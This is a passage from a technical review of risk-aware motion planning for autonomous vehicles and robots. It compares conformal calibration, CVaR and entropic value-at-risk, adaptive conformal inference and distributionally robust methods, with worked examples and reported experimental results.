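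Wang and Dobriban ran the X-ray task with two loss tables. With the original table, ROCP and RAC performed similarly, although ROCP made fewer critical mistakes. When they multiplied the losses from severe mismatches by ten, RAC's average loss rose sharply at larger values of $\eta$, while ROCP's average loss stayed stable and its critical mistakes fell almost to zero.

They also built a toy driving task from the BDD100K collection of road images. An object detector estimates whether a person or vehicle is close ahead and whether a vehicle is close on the left or right, and the method picks an action for each image. ROCP again made fewer critical mistakes than RAC in the hazardous states, and RAC's average loss began to rise once $\eta$ passed about 3%. This is the closest any of these methods has come to real driving, but each decision is made on a still image and does not affect the next,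 and the losses come from a formula.

### When the planner minimises CVaR

A planner that minimises CVaR arrives at a prediction set too, but by a different route. Farzaneh and Simeone, whose calibration bound came up in connection with tail averages, first suppose that the true distribution is known. CVaR is a minimum over a threshold $t$, so one can fix $t$, find the best policy for it, and then search for the best $t$. For a fixed $t$, the choice separates by scene. The best action is the one with the smallest expected excess loss,

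$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell(a,Y)-t,\,0)\mid X=x\big].$$

The outcomes whose loss under the chosen action is at most the best threshold $t^*$ form a prediction set. If losses vary continuously, the set's coverage equals the CVaR level, so CVaR at 95% gives a set with 95% coverage.

This set depends on the action, so the planner can't compute it first and then decide. The max-min rule minimizes the maximum loss inside its set, whereas the CVaR rule minimizes the average excess outside its own. To calculate that excess, the planner needs the probabilities and losses of the outcomes that the set leaves out. At crossing A, with a collision loss of 100 and $t=6$, the expected excess is 9.4 for continuing, 1.9 for swerving and 0 for braking.

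Farzaneh and Simeone illustrate the difference between VaR and CVaR with a radio beam aimed at a phone whose estimated direction is off by 3° to one side or the other. Their CVaR rule averages the worst 30% of outcomes. When neither side has a probability of 70%, both rules aim near the middle. Once one side reaches 70%, the VaR rule swings the beam fully to that side, because the other side no longer affects VaR, while the CVaR rule moves the beam gradually. A VaR planner could likewise stop allowing for a cyclist's left turn as soon as its probability fell below $\eta$.

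In practice the distribution is unknown, so a predictive model supplies the probabilities and each candidate $t$ gives a different policy. The calibration data then show how each policy performs on real outcomes. Let $\rho_i(t)$ be the excess loss over $t$ in case $i$, divided by the share of outcomes in the tail. If this penalty never exceeds $B$, there are $m$ candidates and the confidence is $1-\delta$, the CVaR of every candidate policy is at most

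$$t+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\rho_i(t)+B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(m/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The method picks the candidate with the lowest bound if that bound is within the limit. Otherwise, it certifies no policy. This high-probability guarantee requires independent cases, but not an accurate model or losses that fall steadily as $t$ changes.

In the earlier radio-beam task with 12,000 calibration cases, the method stayed within its limit even though the model's electromagnetic parameters were off by about 20%. The VaR baseline did worse there partly because it is designed to control a quantile rather than CVaR.

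### Which preferences coverage serves

With a collision loss of 100 and accurate probabilities, the criteria lead to three different actions at crossing A:

| What the planner wants | Crossing A | Crossing B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average certificate, 95% coverage overall | Continue | Brake |
| The same, with 95% coverage for each action | Swerve | Brake |
| Lowest expected loss | Swerve | Brake |
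| Lowest CVaR at 95% | Brake | Brake |

A coverage guarantee is enough when all misses are about equally bad. An example is a comfort zone around the car, where a second system handles any intrusion. If some manoeuvres have to be defensible individually, coverage should hold for each action. A designer who would accept a few more scrapes to avoid one serious crash needs a guarantee on expected loss, with a realistic severity scale, and one who is accountable for the worst outcomes needs a guarantee on the tail average of the loss.

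A planner can sometimes lower $\eta$ instead of changing the risk measure. In Wang and Dobriban's formula, the collision at A doesn't affect the choice between continuing and braking as long as $\eta$ times its loss stays below 6, the loss from braking. An $\eta$ of 5% allows a collision loss of up to 120. An $\eta$ of 0.1% allows up to 6,000 but requires at least 999 calibration cases. A collision loss of 100,000 would require an $\eta$ of 0.006% and at least 16,666 cases, and the coverage would have to hold at crossing A itself.

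## What can be guaranteed while conditions change during operation?

A vehicle that adjusts its caution after every step can keep its long-run miss rate, average loss or CVaR near a chosen limit no matter how conditions change, provided that some setting is cautious enough to be safe. The guarantee covers the whole run rather than any particular moment, so accidents can still happen early or close together.

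### Why a margin fixed in advance stops being valid

Suppose the car with the 0.8 m margin drives into heavy rain and its prediction errors double. The margin now covers only pedestrians whose error would have been at most 0.4 m in dry weather. If 70 of the 99 recorded errors were that small, coverage falls from 95% to about 70%, and the drop isn't visible in the calibration data.

The planner can also cause this problem itself. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) points out that recordings of people crossing in front of a slow car are not exchangeable with a new scene in which the car accelerates. Recalibrating on new recordings doesn't solve this, because changing the margin changes the plan, which changes how people walk, which in turn requires another margin.

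### Adjusting the margin after every miss

Adaptive conformal inference gives up exchangeability and corrects the margin from experience. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep the target miscoverage $\eta$ but calculate each margin at a working level $\eta_t$, which they update after each step:

$$\eta_{t+1}=\eta_t+\gamma(\eta-m_t).$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 if the truth fell outside the region (a miss) and 0 otherwise (a hit), and $\gamma$ is now a step size. With $\eta=5\%$ and $\gamma=0.005$, a miss lowers the working level by 0.00475, which widens the next region. A hit raises the level by 0.00025, so nineteen hits offset one miss.

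The proof needs no assumption about the data. Once the working level falls below zero, the region is infinite and a miss is impossible, so the level can only rise. It therefore never falls below $-\gamma$. Each hit raises the level by a fixed amount and each miss lowers it by a fixed amount, so this floor also limits the number of misses. In the example, where the level starts at 5%, the number of misses is at most 5% of the steps plus 11, however long the run. After 1,100 steps, the miss rate is at most 6%.

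Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on forecasts of stock market volatility with a 90% coverage target. The comparison method kept the level fixed but recalculated its margin every day from the last 1,250 trading days. It failed to cover the mortgage company Fannie Mae's volatility in the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method stayed near 90%. So regular recalibration on recent data may not be enough. Gibbs and Candès chose the four stocks they plotted from a set of 12 because the comparison method clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method did well on all 12.

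Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, put these regions into an MPC planner. They run a separate update for each look-ahead time, which raises a problem of timing. The error of a prediction ten steps ahead is unknown until ten steps later, so the planner has to use the error of the prediction it made ten steps ago. At their rate of 20 updates a second, the margin at the end of the plan reacts half a second late. The safety theorem depends only on the one-step margins, as it did for Lindemann and colleagues. It states that the probability of keeping the required clearance, averaged over $T$ steps, is at least

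$$1-\eta-\frac{\eta_1+\gamma}{T\gamma},$$

provided the optimisation has a solution at every step. A planner can't avoid an infinite region, so in practice they cap the margin at the largest error that the obstacle's limited acceleration allows.

They tested the adaptive planner on a simulated drone dodging a thrown frisbee, with 1,000 simulations for each allowed failure rate. The optimisation was feasible 83.8% of the time at a failure rate of 2.5%, and 80.9% at 5%. When it was feasible, the drone avoided the frisbee in 99.2% and 100% of cases. With an extended Kalman filter, which treats the prediction errors as Gaussian, the optimisation was feasible about 97% of the time, and the drone always avoided the frisbee when it was. The adaptive planner was more efficient, passing the frisbee at 55% to 64% of the distance the filter left. But the theorem requires the optimisation to be feasible,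 and this condition failed 16% to 19% of the time. Dixit and colleagues attribute these failures to sudden changes in the size of the prediction regions when the step size is too large, and suggest backup controllers for those moments.

### Adjusting the planner's caution directly

Adaptive conformal inference widens the regions after any misprediction, including one about a pedestrian on the far side of the square. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, leave out prediction regions and adjust the planner according to the losses it incurs. Their caution parameter can be any setting that makes the planner more careful, such as the weight it gives to staying away from people. With losses between 0 and 1, a limit $\alpha$ on the average loss, and larger $\lambda$ meaning more caution, the update is

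$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\gamma(\ell_t-\alpha).$$

A loss above $\alpha$ makes the planner more careful, and a loss below it makes the planner bolder.

The guarantee requires the planner to be "eventually safe", meaning that there is a setting $\lambda^{\text{safe}}$ and a number of steps $K$ such that, if $\lambda$ stays at or above $\lambda^{\text{safe}}$ for $K$ steps, the average loss over those steps is at most $\alpha$, however other agents behave. The $K$ steps allow for the time a vehicle needs to slow down or turn. Earlier proofs for adaptive methods required the cautious setting to work within a single step.

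To prove the bound, add up the updates over $t$ steps and rearrange:

$$\frac1t\sum_{s=1}^{t}\ell_s=\alpha+\frac{\lambda_{t+1}-\lambda_1}{\gamma t}.$$

The average loss can exceed $\alpha$ by much only if $\lambda$ has risen a long way, and it can't rise above $\lambda^{\text{safe}}+K\gamma$. Suppose it did so for the first time at some step. Since $\lambda$ moves by at most $\gamma$ at a time, it must have been above $\lambda^{\text{safe}}$ throughout the previous $K$ steps. The average loss over those steps was then at most $\alpha$, so $\lambda$ ended them no higher than it began. It must already have been above the ceiling $K$ steps earlier, which contradicts the assumption that this was the first time. If the starting value is no more than $\gamma$ above the safe setting, then for every $t\ge K$

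$$\frac1t\sum_{s=1}^{t}\ell_s\;\le\;\alpha+\frac{(\lambda^{\text{safe}}-\lambda_1)/\gamma+K}{t}.$$

For example, with a starting value 1 below the safe setting, a step size of 0.05 and $K=10$, the added term is $(20+10)/t=30/t$. After 1,000 steps it is 0.03, so a planner with a limit of 0.01 has a guarantee of 0.04. The added term falls to 0.001 after 30,000 steps, or 50 minutes at ten steps a second. If the planner starts at the safe setting, the added term is only $10/t$.

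The theorem depends on the eventually-safe condition, but it doesn't require exchangeable data, an accurate predictor or a loss that falls steadily with caution. Prediction regions always meet this condition because a region can be expanded to include everything. Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge that a vehicle may have no safe setting, and that establishing one takes knowledge of the particular system. Standing still isn't always enough, since someone can walk or drive into a stationary car.

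### A robot in a recorded crowd

Lekeufack and colleagues tested the controller on a video from the Stanford Drone Dataset, which contains overhead recordings of people on a university campus. A simulated robot had to cross a busy area among the recorded pedestrians. The loss at each time step was the negative of the distance to the nearest person, and the target was an average distance of at least 2 m. Because this loss is in metres, the step sizes are much larger than in the example above.

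| Planner | Step size | Time to goal (s) | Collision | Closest distance (m) | Average distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for closeness | – | 8.6 | yes | 0.16 | 4.1 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 0 | 27.2 | yes | 0.08 | 5.2 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 0.01 | 26.7 | yes | 0.80 | 4.6 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 0.1 | 24.7 | yes | 0.79 | 4.8 |
| Conformal controller | 50 | 20.0 | yes | 0.61 | 3.3 |
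| Conformal controller | 100 | 17.4 | no | 1.14 | 3.8 |
| Conformal controller | 500 | 17.3 | no | 1.12 | 4.0 |
| Conformal controller | 1,000 | 16.2 | no | 1.27 | 3.6 |
| Fixed, very cautious | – | never | no | 2.27 | 6.3 |

The conformal controller reached the goal sooner than the planner using adaptive conformal inference at every step size. The controller collided at the lowest step size, 50, because the penalty for closeness grew too slowly to keep the robot away from people. The adaptive planner collided because its regions sometimes grew too late for the robot to swerve, and sometimes grew so large that the robot had no route and stood still while pedestrians walked into it. The pedestrians were recorded without the robot and could not step around it, so the test is probably too harsh on planners that stop. All the runs used one video with the same start and goal, so the difference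 between step sizes of 50 and 100 may be specific to that scene.

The run that ended in a collision had an average distance of 3.3 m, well above the target. The planner that ignored people also met the target, with an average of 4.1 m. An average distance of 2 m doesn't exclude a collision, because one step in contact with a person and two steps at 3 m average 2 m. Extra clearance at some steps offsets dangerously small distances at others. A loss that counts only missing clearance would prevent this, as it did for system B. The controller also becomes less conservative whenever the nearest person is more than 2 m away.

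Averages suit their second test better. A robot picks items from a simulated conveyor belt, and the controller sets the belt's speed so that at most 5% of grasps fail. A dropped item does the same harm whenever it falls, so the total is what counts. Over 2,000 steps, the controller performed about as well as the best fixed speed chosen with full knowledge of the failure rates.

### Controlling the worst losses during operation

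The proof above works by adding up losses, so it doesn't apply directly to CVaR. Chen and colleagues get around this with Rockafellar–Uryasev conformal inference, which uses the same formula as offline CVaR control but learns the threshold while the system runs. Write $c$ for the threshold, since $t$ now counts steps, and let losses lie between 0 and 1. After each step the method forms a new loss,

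$$\tilde\ell_t=c_t+\frac{\max(\ell_t-c_t,0)}{1-\beta},$$

and makes two nested updates. The outer one adjusts caution as before, with the new loss in place of the old:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\gamma(\tilde\ell_t-\alpha).$$

The inner one chooses the threshold that would have worked best so far, with a penalty for moving far from the middle of the range:

$$c_{t+1}=\arg\min_{0\le c\le 1}\left\{\sum_{s=1}^{t}\left(c+\frac{\max(\ell_s-c,0)}{1-\beta}\right)+\sqrt{q_t}\,\big(c-\tfrac12\big)^2\right\}.$$

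The number $q_t$ grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, so the penalty steadies the threshold early on and matters less as data accumulate.

Suppose the limit on CVaR at 90% is 0.1, the threshold is 0.05 and the step size is 0.05. A step without loss lowers $\lambda$ by 0.0025, while a step with a loss of 0.3 raises it by 0.1225. It takes 49 steps without loss to undo that increase.

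Chen and colleagues prove that the CVaR of the losses incurred over $T$ steps exceeds $\alpha$ by at most a constant times $1/\sqrt T$, even if an adversary chooses the losses. For expected loss, the excess shrinks as $1/T$. The CVaR bound shrinks more slowly because the controller has to learn a threshold that may keep changing. In the worst case, the total regret from using the learned thresholds instead of the best fixed one grows as $\sqrt T$, and the paper shows that no learning method can avoid this.

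The constants are large. For CVaR at 90%, the main term is about $29/\sqrt T$, which is 0.29 after 10,000 steps. Smaller terms add about 0.05 if the starting distance is 1 and the step size is 0.05, so a planner with a target limit of 0.1 has a proven limit of more than 0.4. Reducing the main term to 0.01 takes about 8.6 million steps, or ten days of continuous driving at ten steps a second. At the 99% level, the main term is about 25 after 10,000 steps, which exceeds the largest possible loss of 1.

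A designer who needs a tighter bound can fix the threshold in advance. If $c=0$ and the safe setting has no loss, the proof of Lekeufack and colleagues applies to the new loss. With the same starting distance and step size, the excess is then about $30/T$, or 0.003 after 10,000 steps. But as in offline calibration, a threshold of 0 is needlessly strict when small losses are common.

In tests, the learned threshold did far better than the worst-case bound. One test used it to filter a language model's answers for toxicity, with a limit of 0.1 on CVaR at 85%. The CVaR settled close to the limit whether the mix of answers was stable, gradually became more toxic, or changed in jumps. A fixed filter calibrated on the first 1,000 samples kept CVaR well below the limit and blocked more answers than it needed to.

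The other test divided money between US shares and government bonds from 1991 to 2025, with a limit of 0.01 on the 85% CVaR of daily losses. The CVaR over the preceding 180 days rose modestly during the 2008 crisis and the turbulence after 2020, but otherwise stayed close to the limit. Over the full period of roughly 8,800 trading days, the main term of the bound would be about 15% of the range of possible losses.

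These results show that the method can track a moving tail, but they are weaker evidence of safety. Both tests discard the first 100 rounds, when the controller has the least data. The proof also assumes that the controller always has a fallback with the smallest possible loss. The text filter has one because it can show no answer, but an investor who holds only bonds can still lose money.

### What a long-run average permits

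In the example with an added term of $30/t$ and a limit of 0.01, the guarantee allows a total loss of $0.01t+30$ after $t$ steps. If a step with a collision has a loss of 1, 40 of the first 1,000 steps can have collisions, possibly in a row. Every one of the first 30 steps can have a collision. A rule for prediction regions could even meet a 5% miscoverage target without using the data, by covering everything on 19 of every 20 steps and nothing on the twentieth. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues count time-averaged guarantees among the undesirable features of adaptive methods for this reason.

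A long run without losses can make the next cluster of losses worse. In the same example, 10,000 loss-free steps lower $\lambda$ by 5, and the controller then needs about 100 steps at the maximum loss to become as cautious as it was before. Control engineers call this windup. The designer can prevent it by setting a floor on $\lambda$. The floor only adds caution, so the proof still holds, and it now applies from any starting point. With a floor 1 below the safe setting, every stretch of 1,000 steps, not just the first, has an average loss of at most $\alpha+0.03$.

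Larger steps shorten the dangerous period. Increasing the step size from 0.05 to 0.5 reduces the added term from $30/t$ to $12/t$, but no step size can reduce the part that comes from $K$, the time the vehicle needs to respond. Larger steps also make the margin swing, which can cause problems for an optimiser, as the frisbee test showed. To avoid choosing one step size, Dixit and colleagues ran ten in parallel, from 0.0008 to 0.13, and gave more weight to those that had recently worked well.

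The controller can also learn from near misses instead of waiting for collisions. If the loss rises from 0 at a distance of 2 m to 1 at contact, passing someone at 0.5 m has a loss of 0.75 and makes the planner more careful before it hits anyone. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, build severity into adaptive conformal inference, which otherwise responds identically to a near miss and a catastrophe. They replace $m_t$ in the update with

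$$m_t\,(1+w\,s_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the severity of the safety violation, from 0 for none to 1 for the worst, and $w$ is a weight. With $w=10$, a harmless miss still counts as one miss, but a violation of half the maximum severity counts as six. If the long-run average of this quantity is at most 5%, the miss rate is at most 5% and the average severity per step at most 0.005.

In experiments, Wu and colleagues found that violations were rarer and less severe than with the standard method. Some of that improvement comes from how the method counts violations, because they use up the 5% allowance faster and the method has to be more cautious to meet the same nominal target. The method also makes its stronger correction only after the violation.

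A backup policy is the only one of these remedies that can prevent the first accident. The planner hands over control when it finds no safe plan or when $\lambda$ reaches the safe setting, and the backup brakes or pulls over. If the backup works from every state in which it may have to take over, safety no longer depends on the average, and the adaptive rule affects only how often the journey is interrupted. That condition requires a separate proof, which is difficult on a motorway, where stopping in the lane is itself dangerous.

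### A guarantee for each drive

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues keep a probability guarantee for every drive by assuming a limit on how strongly people react to the car. The car drives one fixed plan many times, and conformal prediction sets a margin from those drives. Before changing the plan, the planner calculates how far the change could shift a pedestrian's path and includes that shift in the new margin. Suppose a pedestrian's path shifts by at most 0.5 m for each 1 m/s² of change in the car's planned acceleration. A new plan that differs by at most 0.4 m/s² then needs an extra 0.2 m of margin.

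Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues report that the method remained safe and settled on a stable margin in simulations of a car with a pedestrian and of a quadcopter. It has to start from a margin already known to be safe, and with 5% miscoverage and 95% confidence it needs about 600 drives with each plan before the next change. The car also can't revise its plan during a drive, even if a pedestrian does something unexpected. Most importantly, someone has to supply a limit on how strongly people react. If pedestrians react more strongly than assumed, the guarantee for each drive fails. The long-run average methods need no such limit.

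## What does a risk figure computed from a predictive model guarantee?

A risk figure computed from a predictive model limits the real risk only if the model's probabilities are right. The calculation tests a plan against the model's own simulated futures, not observed outcomes, so a biased model can give a dangerous plan a low figure. The advantage of such a figure is that it can rise in dangerous scenes and fall in quiet ones, whereas a single calibrated margin stays the same.

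### Planning against sampled futures

The planner first draws $N$ futures from a probabilistic predictor, for example 50 versions of the next five seconds. For a candidate plan $u$, it computes the missing clearance $Z_i(u)$ in each future and applies Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula to the results:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\beta(u)=\min_t\left\{t+\frac{1}{(1-\beta)N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\big(Z_i(u)-t,\,0\big)\right\}.$$

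At the 90% level with 50 futures, CVaR is the average of the worst five. If the car falls short by 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 m in those five, CVaR is 0.4 m. An MPC planner can optimize its objective over plans whose CVaR stays within a limit, or it can add CVaR to the objective as a penalty. A strict limit may rule out every plan, while a penalty always leaves the planner with one, though it may be dangerous.

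Lew, Bonalli and Pavone (2023), in *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation*, apply the limit to the whole trajectory. They find the worst moment in each sampled future, then compute CVaR over those worst moments. Their loss is the negative of the clearance. If its CVaR at 90% is at most 0, the probability of a collision is at most 10%, although surplus clearance in some of the worst futures can again offset an overlap in others. They prove that the plans approach the optimal ones as the number of samples grows, and they bound the error for a finite number. Both results assume that the designer's model of the uncertainty is correct.

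As with recorded runs, estimating risk over a narrower tail takes more samples. *Importance Sampling for Minimization of Tail Risks* (2023) reports that the number needed is inversely proportional to the size of the tail. If the model gives a pedestrian a 2% chance of turning back, a sample of 50 futures will miss this case 36% of the time, and a sample of ten will miss it 82% of the time.

Small samples also make the estimate too low on average. With ten futures, CVaR at 90% is the largest sampled loss. For normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, that averages 0.46 m, while the true CVaR is 0.53 m. Optimisation adds to this bias by favouring plans whose dangerous futures are missing from the sample. Importance sampling helps by drawing more futures from the tail and reducing their weight to compensate. However, *An adaptive importance sampling algorithm for risk-averse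 optimization* (2025) describes optimising CVaR as significantly more computationally demanding than optimising the mean.

### Entropic value-at-risk and other coherent measures

A designer can also choose a more cautious measure. Dixit, Ahmadi and Burdick (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Motion Planning using Entropic Value-at-Risk*, limit the entropic value-at-risk of the distance by which the vehicle intrudes into an obstacle:

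$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\beta(Z)=\inf_{s>0}\frac1s\ln\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{sZ}]}{1-\beta}.$$

Entropic value-at-risk at level $\beta$ is the largest expected loss over all distributions whose relative entropy with respect to the predictive model is at most $-\ln(1-\beta)$, or 2.3 at the 90% level. For normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, VaR at 90% is 0.38 m, CVaR is 0.53 m and entropic value-at-risk is 0.64 m. The planner doesn't sample, because it assumes a finite list of possible obstacle positions with known probabilities.

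In one test, an obstacle had a 75% probability of being in one place and a 25% probability of being in another. Over 100 runs at each level, the entropic planner collided in 6% of runs at the 50% level and in none at 70% or 90%. The CVaR planner collided in 17% of runs at 50% and 70%, and in 7% at 90%. At 90%, both measures equal the deeper of the two possible intrusions, because each position has a probability above 10%. The difference in collisions at that level must therefore have another cause, perhaps the random starting points or a solver that settles on different locally optimal paths.

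In 2022 Dixit and colleagues extended the planner to coherent risk measures in general and to random disturbances in the vehicle's motion. They also bounded the chance that a planner with a feasible plan at one step will have none at the next, whereas Lindemann and colleagues had to assume that a plan always exists. At the 90% level, the bound is 10%. In 50 simulated runs, the optimisation failed 2.7% of the time with CVaR and never with entropic value-at-risk.

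That caution required a lot of computation. Each step took 6.3 seconds to compute with CVaR, 42.3 seconds with entropic value-at-risk, and 3.6 seconds with a measure based on total variation distance, which mixes CVaR with the worst case. In a simulated quadcopter flight using this last measure, a 0.02-second step took 5.4 seconds to compute, 270 times too long for real-time control.

### A driving planner that samples traffic

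More recent planners use neural networks to generate the futures. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic trajectories step by step. The model generates ten joint futures for the nearby road users over five seconds. At each of ten moments, the planner computes the shortfall in clearance in every future and penalises the CVaR, which is the average of the worst tenth. With ten futures, the worst tenth is a single future, so the CVaR equals the largest shortfall in the sample.

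The predictor and planner train together, but with only one sampled future per training case, so the tail average has an effect only when the car drives. Meng and colleagues compared the planner with DIPP, which plans against a single predicted future, and GameFormer, which treats the interaction between drivers as a game. The first two rows of the table give the share of five-second plans that would have hit another vehicle. The last two give the share of 100 simulated drives with no collision and no departure from the route.

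| Test | Meng and colleagues | DIPP | GameFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, Waymo data | 0.96% | 3.71% | 6.87% |
| Collisions, Argoverse 2 data | 4.63% | 12.37% | 6.82% |
| Successful drives, Waymo data | 96% | 67% | 45% |
| Successful drives, Argoverse 2 data | 92% | 93% | 92% |

The gain on the Waymo drives is large, but CVaR probably accounts for little of it. When Meng and colleagues replaced the predicted futures with a simple extrapolation of each vehicle's speed and turning rate, the success rate fell only to 91%. When they started the optimiser from zero instead of from the controls suggested by the network, the success rate fell to 66%. No test removed CVaR alone. The other vehicles replayed their recorded paths, so they could not make way for the car or react badly to it.

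Collision rates on the Waymo data were similar with 5, 10 and 20 sampled futures, at 1.09%, 0.96% and 1.30% respectively. Meng and colleagues argue that a few samples are enough because vehicles have few plausible paths and the diffusion model concentrates on the likely ones. This is a good reason to expect the samples to represent typical futures accurately, but a tail average depends on unlikely futures. They do not prove a bound on the risk, even under the model's own distribution.

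### When the model is wrong

Let the prediction error be the distance by which a pedestrian ends up closer to the car than predicted, and suppose a model treats this error as normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3 m. CVaR at 90% is then $1.755\times0.3=0.53$ m. If the planner uses this as its margin, about 4% of errors will exceed it under this model.

Now suppose that the model was trained on people strolling across a campus, but the car is driving past a railway station where people hurry. If the true mean error there is 0.5 m, about 46% of errors exceed the 0.53 m margin, and the true CVaR is 1.03 m. Drawing a million more samples from the model would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong figure, 0.53 m. Setting the margin to the model's entropic value-at-risk, 0.64 m, would still leave about 32% of errors outside it.

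Conformal calibration on errors recorded at the station would give a margin of about 0.88 m for 10% miscoverage, even if nobody had noticed the bias. But if the calibration data also came from the campus, the margin would be 0.38 m, and about 65% of the errors at the station would exceed it.

### Protecting against nearby distributions

Distributionally robust CVaR partly protects against a wrong model. The planner limits the highest CVaR among all distributions within a chosen distance of the estimated one. This is usually the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. For example, shifting every error by 0.5 m produces a distribution 0.5 m away.

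If the loss rises metre for metre with the error and the error has no upper limit, a radius of $\theta$ around the estimate $\hat P$ gives

$$\max_{W(Q,\hat P)\le\theta}\mathrm{CVaR}^{Q}_\beta(Z)=\mathrm{CVaR}^{\hat P}_\beta(Z)+\frac{\theta}{1-\beta}.$$

The radius must be at least 0.5 m to include the true distribution at the station. The margin at the 90% level is then $0.53+0.5/0.1=5.53$ m, more than five times the true CVaR. The margin is this large because the same radius also includes a distribution in which the worst tenth of errors are all 5 m larger. A radius of 0.05 m would give a margin of 1.03 m, equal to the true CVaR, even though the true distribution lies far outside that radius. A radius tuned by hand can therefore work well in tests even when the theory behind it doesn't apply.

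If the samples are independent draws from the true distribution and that distribution has light tails, a concentration inequality gives a finite-sample radius within which the true distribution lies with a stated confidence. By a rough calculation, the empirical distribution of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3 m is on average about 0.012 m from that normal distribution. Using this average distance as the radius adds 0.12 m to CVaR at 90% with 1,000 draws and about 0.39 m with 100. High confidence requires a larger radius.

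The samples usually come from the prediction model. The inequality then bounds the error from using a finite number of samples, which a designer could reduce by drawing more, but it does not bound the difference between the model's predictions and what actually happens. Bounding that difference would take recorded outcomes. Since each exact scene occurs only once, the designer would have to pool errors from many scenes, and the result would be an average over scenes, much like a conformal guarantee.

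Safaoui and Summers (2023), in *Distributionally Robust CVaR-Based Safety Filtering for Motion Planning in Uncertain Environments*, give the formal argument for the radius but don't recommend relying on it. They say the resulting guarantee is usually quite conservative and advise tuning the radius, the number of samples and the risk limit until experiments show the desired safety. Their filter changes any planner's plan as little as possible to meet the risk limit. The limit applies separately to each obstacle at each moment, so the risk over a whole drive can be higher.

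Hakobyan and Yang (2020), in *Learning-Based Distributionally Robust Motion Control with Gaussian Processes*, also tuned the radius by experiment. Their planner estimates an obstacle's motion from its last 20 observed positions and draws 50 samples from the estimate. When another vehicle suddenly changed direction on a simulated track, a planner that used the plain sample average collided with it, while the robust planner completed the lap with all three radii tested. Increasing the radius from $4\times10^{-5}$ to $5.5\times10^{-5}$ raised the total cost of the lap by 43%. These results come from a single scenario. The radius measures changes in the coefficients that describe the obstacle's edges, so nobody could have chosen it from a known error in metres. *Distributionally robust risk map for learning-based motion planning and control* (2021) uses the same distributionally robust principle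 to compute the risk of collision at every location around the robot.

Robustness also makes the optimisation harder. *Wasserstein distributionally robust risk-constrained iterative MPC for motion planning* (2023) develops approximations because an earlier version became computationally cumbersome. Hakobyan and Yang needed about 0.7 seconds to compute each 0.01-second step. Safaoui and Summers simplify the problem by replacing the boundary around each obstacle with a straight line. With 500 samples, the solver takes 2.6 milliseconds for each obstacle at each moment, although the complete function call takes 73 milliseconds.

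### What each route does better

The main advantage of a model is that it can adapt the margin to the scene. Suppose errors towards the car are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2 m at a quiet crossing and 0.6 m at a busy one, and the two crossings are equally common. A single conformal margin with 90% coverage across both is about 0.52 m. About 0.5% of errors exceed it at the quiet crossing and almost 20% at the busy one. An accurate model would set a VaR margin of 0.26 m at the quiet crossing and 0.77 m at the busy one, so that 10% of errors exceed the margin at each. The car would then have more room to pass at the quiet crossing and be safer at the busy one.

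The table compares a fixed conformal margin with the two model-based methods.

| | Conformal calibration | CVaR under the model | Distributionally robust CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data beyond training | Held-out cases: 999 or more for CVaR at 90%, if the limit is 1% of the maximum loss | None | None for a tuned radius; recorded outcomes for a justified one |
| Main assumption | Calibration cases and new cases are exchangeable | The model's probabilities are right in this scene | The true distribution lies within the radius |
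| Response to the scene | Same margin everywhere | Margin follows the predicted danger | Margin follows the predicted danger |
| Conservatism | Allowance for one unseen case with the maximum loss | None, and small samples give low estimates | Grows with the radius and with a narrower tail |
| Computing during the drive | Very little for the margin | Many futures for every candidate plan | Usually more than plain CVaR |
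| If the model is wrong | Wider margin, guarantee still valid | No valid limit on the real risk | Valid limit only for errors within the radius |

### Ranking plans with the model and correcting them with data

A designer can combine the two approaches by using the model to estimate how risk differs between scenes and calibration to set the overall scale. Suppose the model's standard deviations for the two crossings are 0.1 and 0.3 m, half the true values. Its VaR margins would be 0.13 and 0.38 m, and about 26% of errors would exceed them at each crossing. The designer can instead divide each recorded error by its predicted standard deviation and find the 90% quantile of that ratio, which is about 2.56. Multiplying the predicted standard deviations by this quantile brings the margins back to 0.26 and 0.77 m.

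The same idea works for complete plans. The planner enlarges every obstacle in the sampled futures by $\lambda$ metres, ranks the candidate plans by their cost and CVaR under the model, and picks the best. The engineer runs this procedure on held-out scenes at each value of $\lambda$, records how much clearance the chosen plan lacked in the actual outcome, and then chooses $\lambda$ using the rules for expected loss or CVaR. Because the calibration runs include the choice of plan, the recorded losses reflect any tendency to choose plans with optimistic predictions. Farzaneh and Simeone's method for radio beams has a similar structure, in which a model proposes policies and calibration data are used to bound their CVaR.

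The method still requires exchangeable scenes and, for the simple rules, a loss that never increases with $\lambda$. Calibration also doesn't correct the model's basic errors. If the model assigns zero probability to a pedestrian turning back, it will rank passing close behind that pedestrian too highly, and a larger $\lambda$ will widen the margin around everyone else as well. With valid calibration, such an error slows progress but doesn't break the guarantee. However, the guarantee is marginal, so it can hold even if the model is badly biased only at night.

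## What have tests in driving shown?

Two studies from 2026 combined CVaR with conformal calibration and tested the combination on driving tasks. In both, calibration compensated for a predictive model's errors. Neither shows that limiting CVaR makes a car safer than limiting miscoverage, because one never tested an ordinary conformal margin and the other kept a coverage guarantee throughout.

### A calibrated tail average inside the planner

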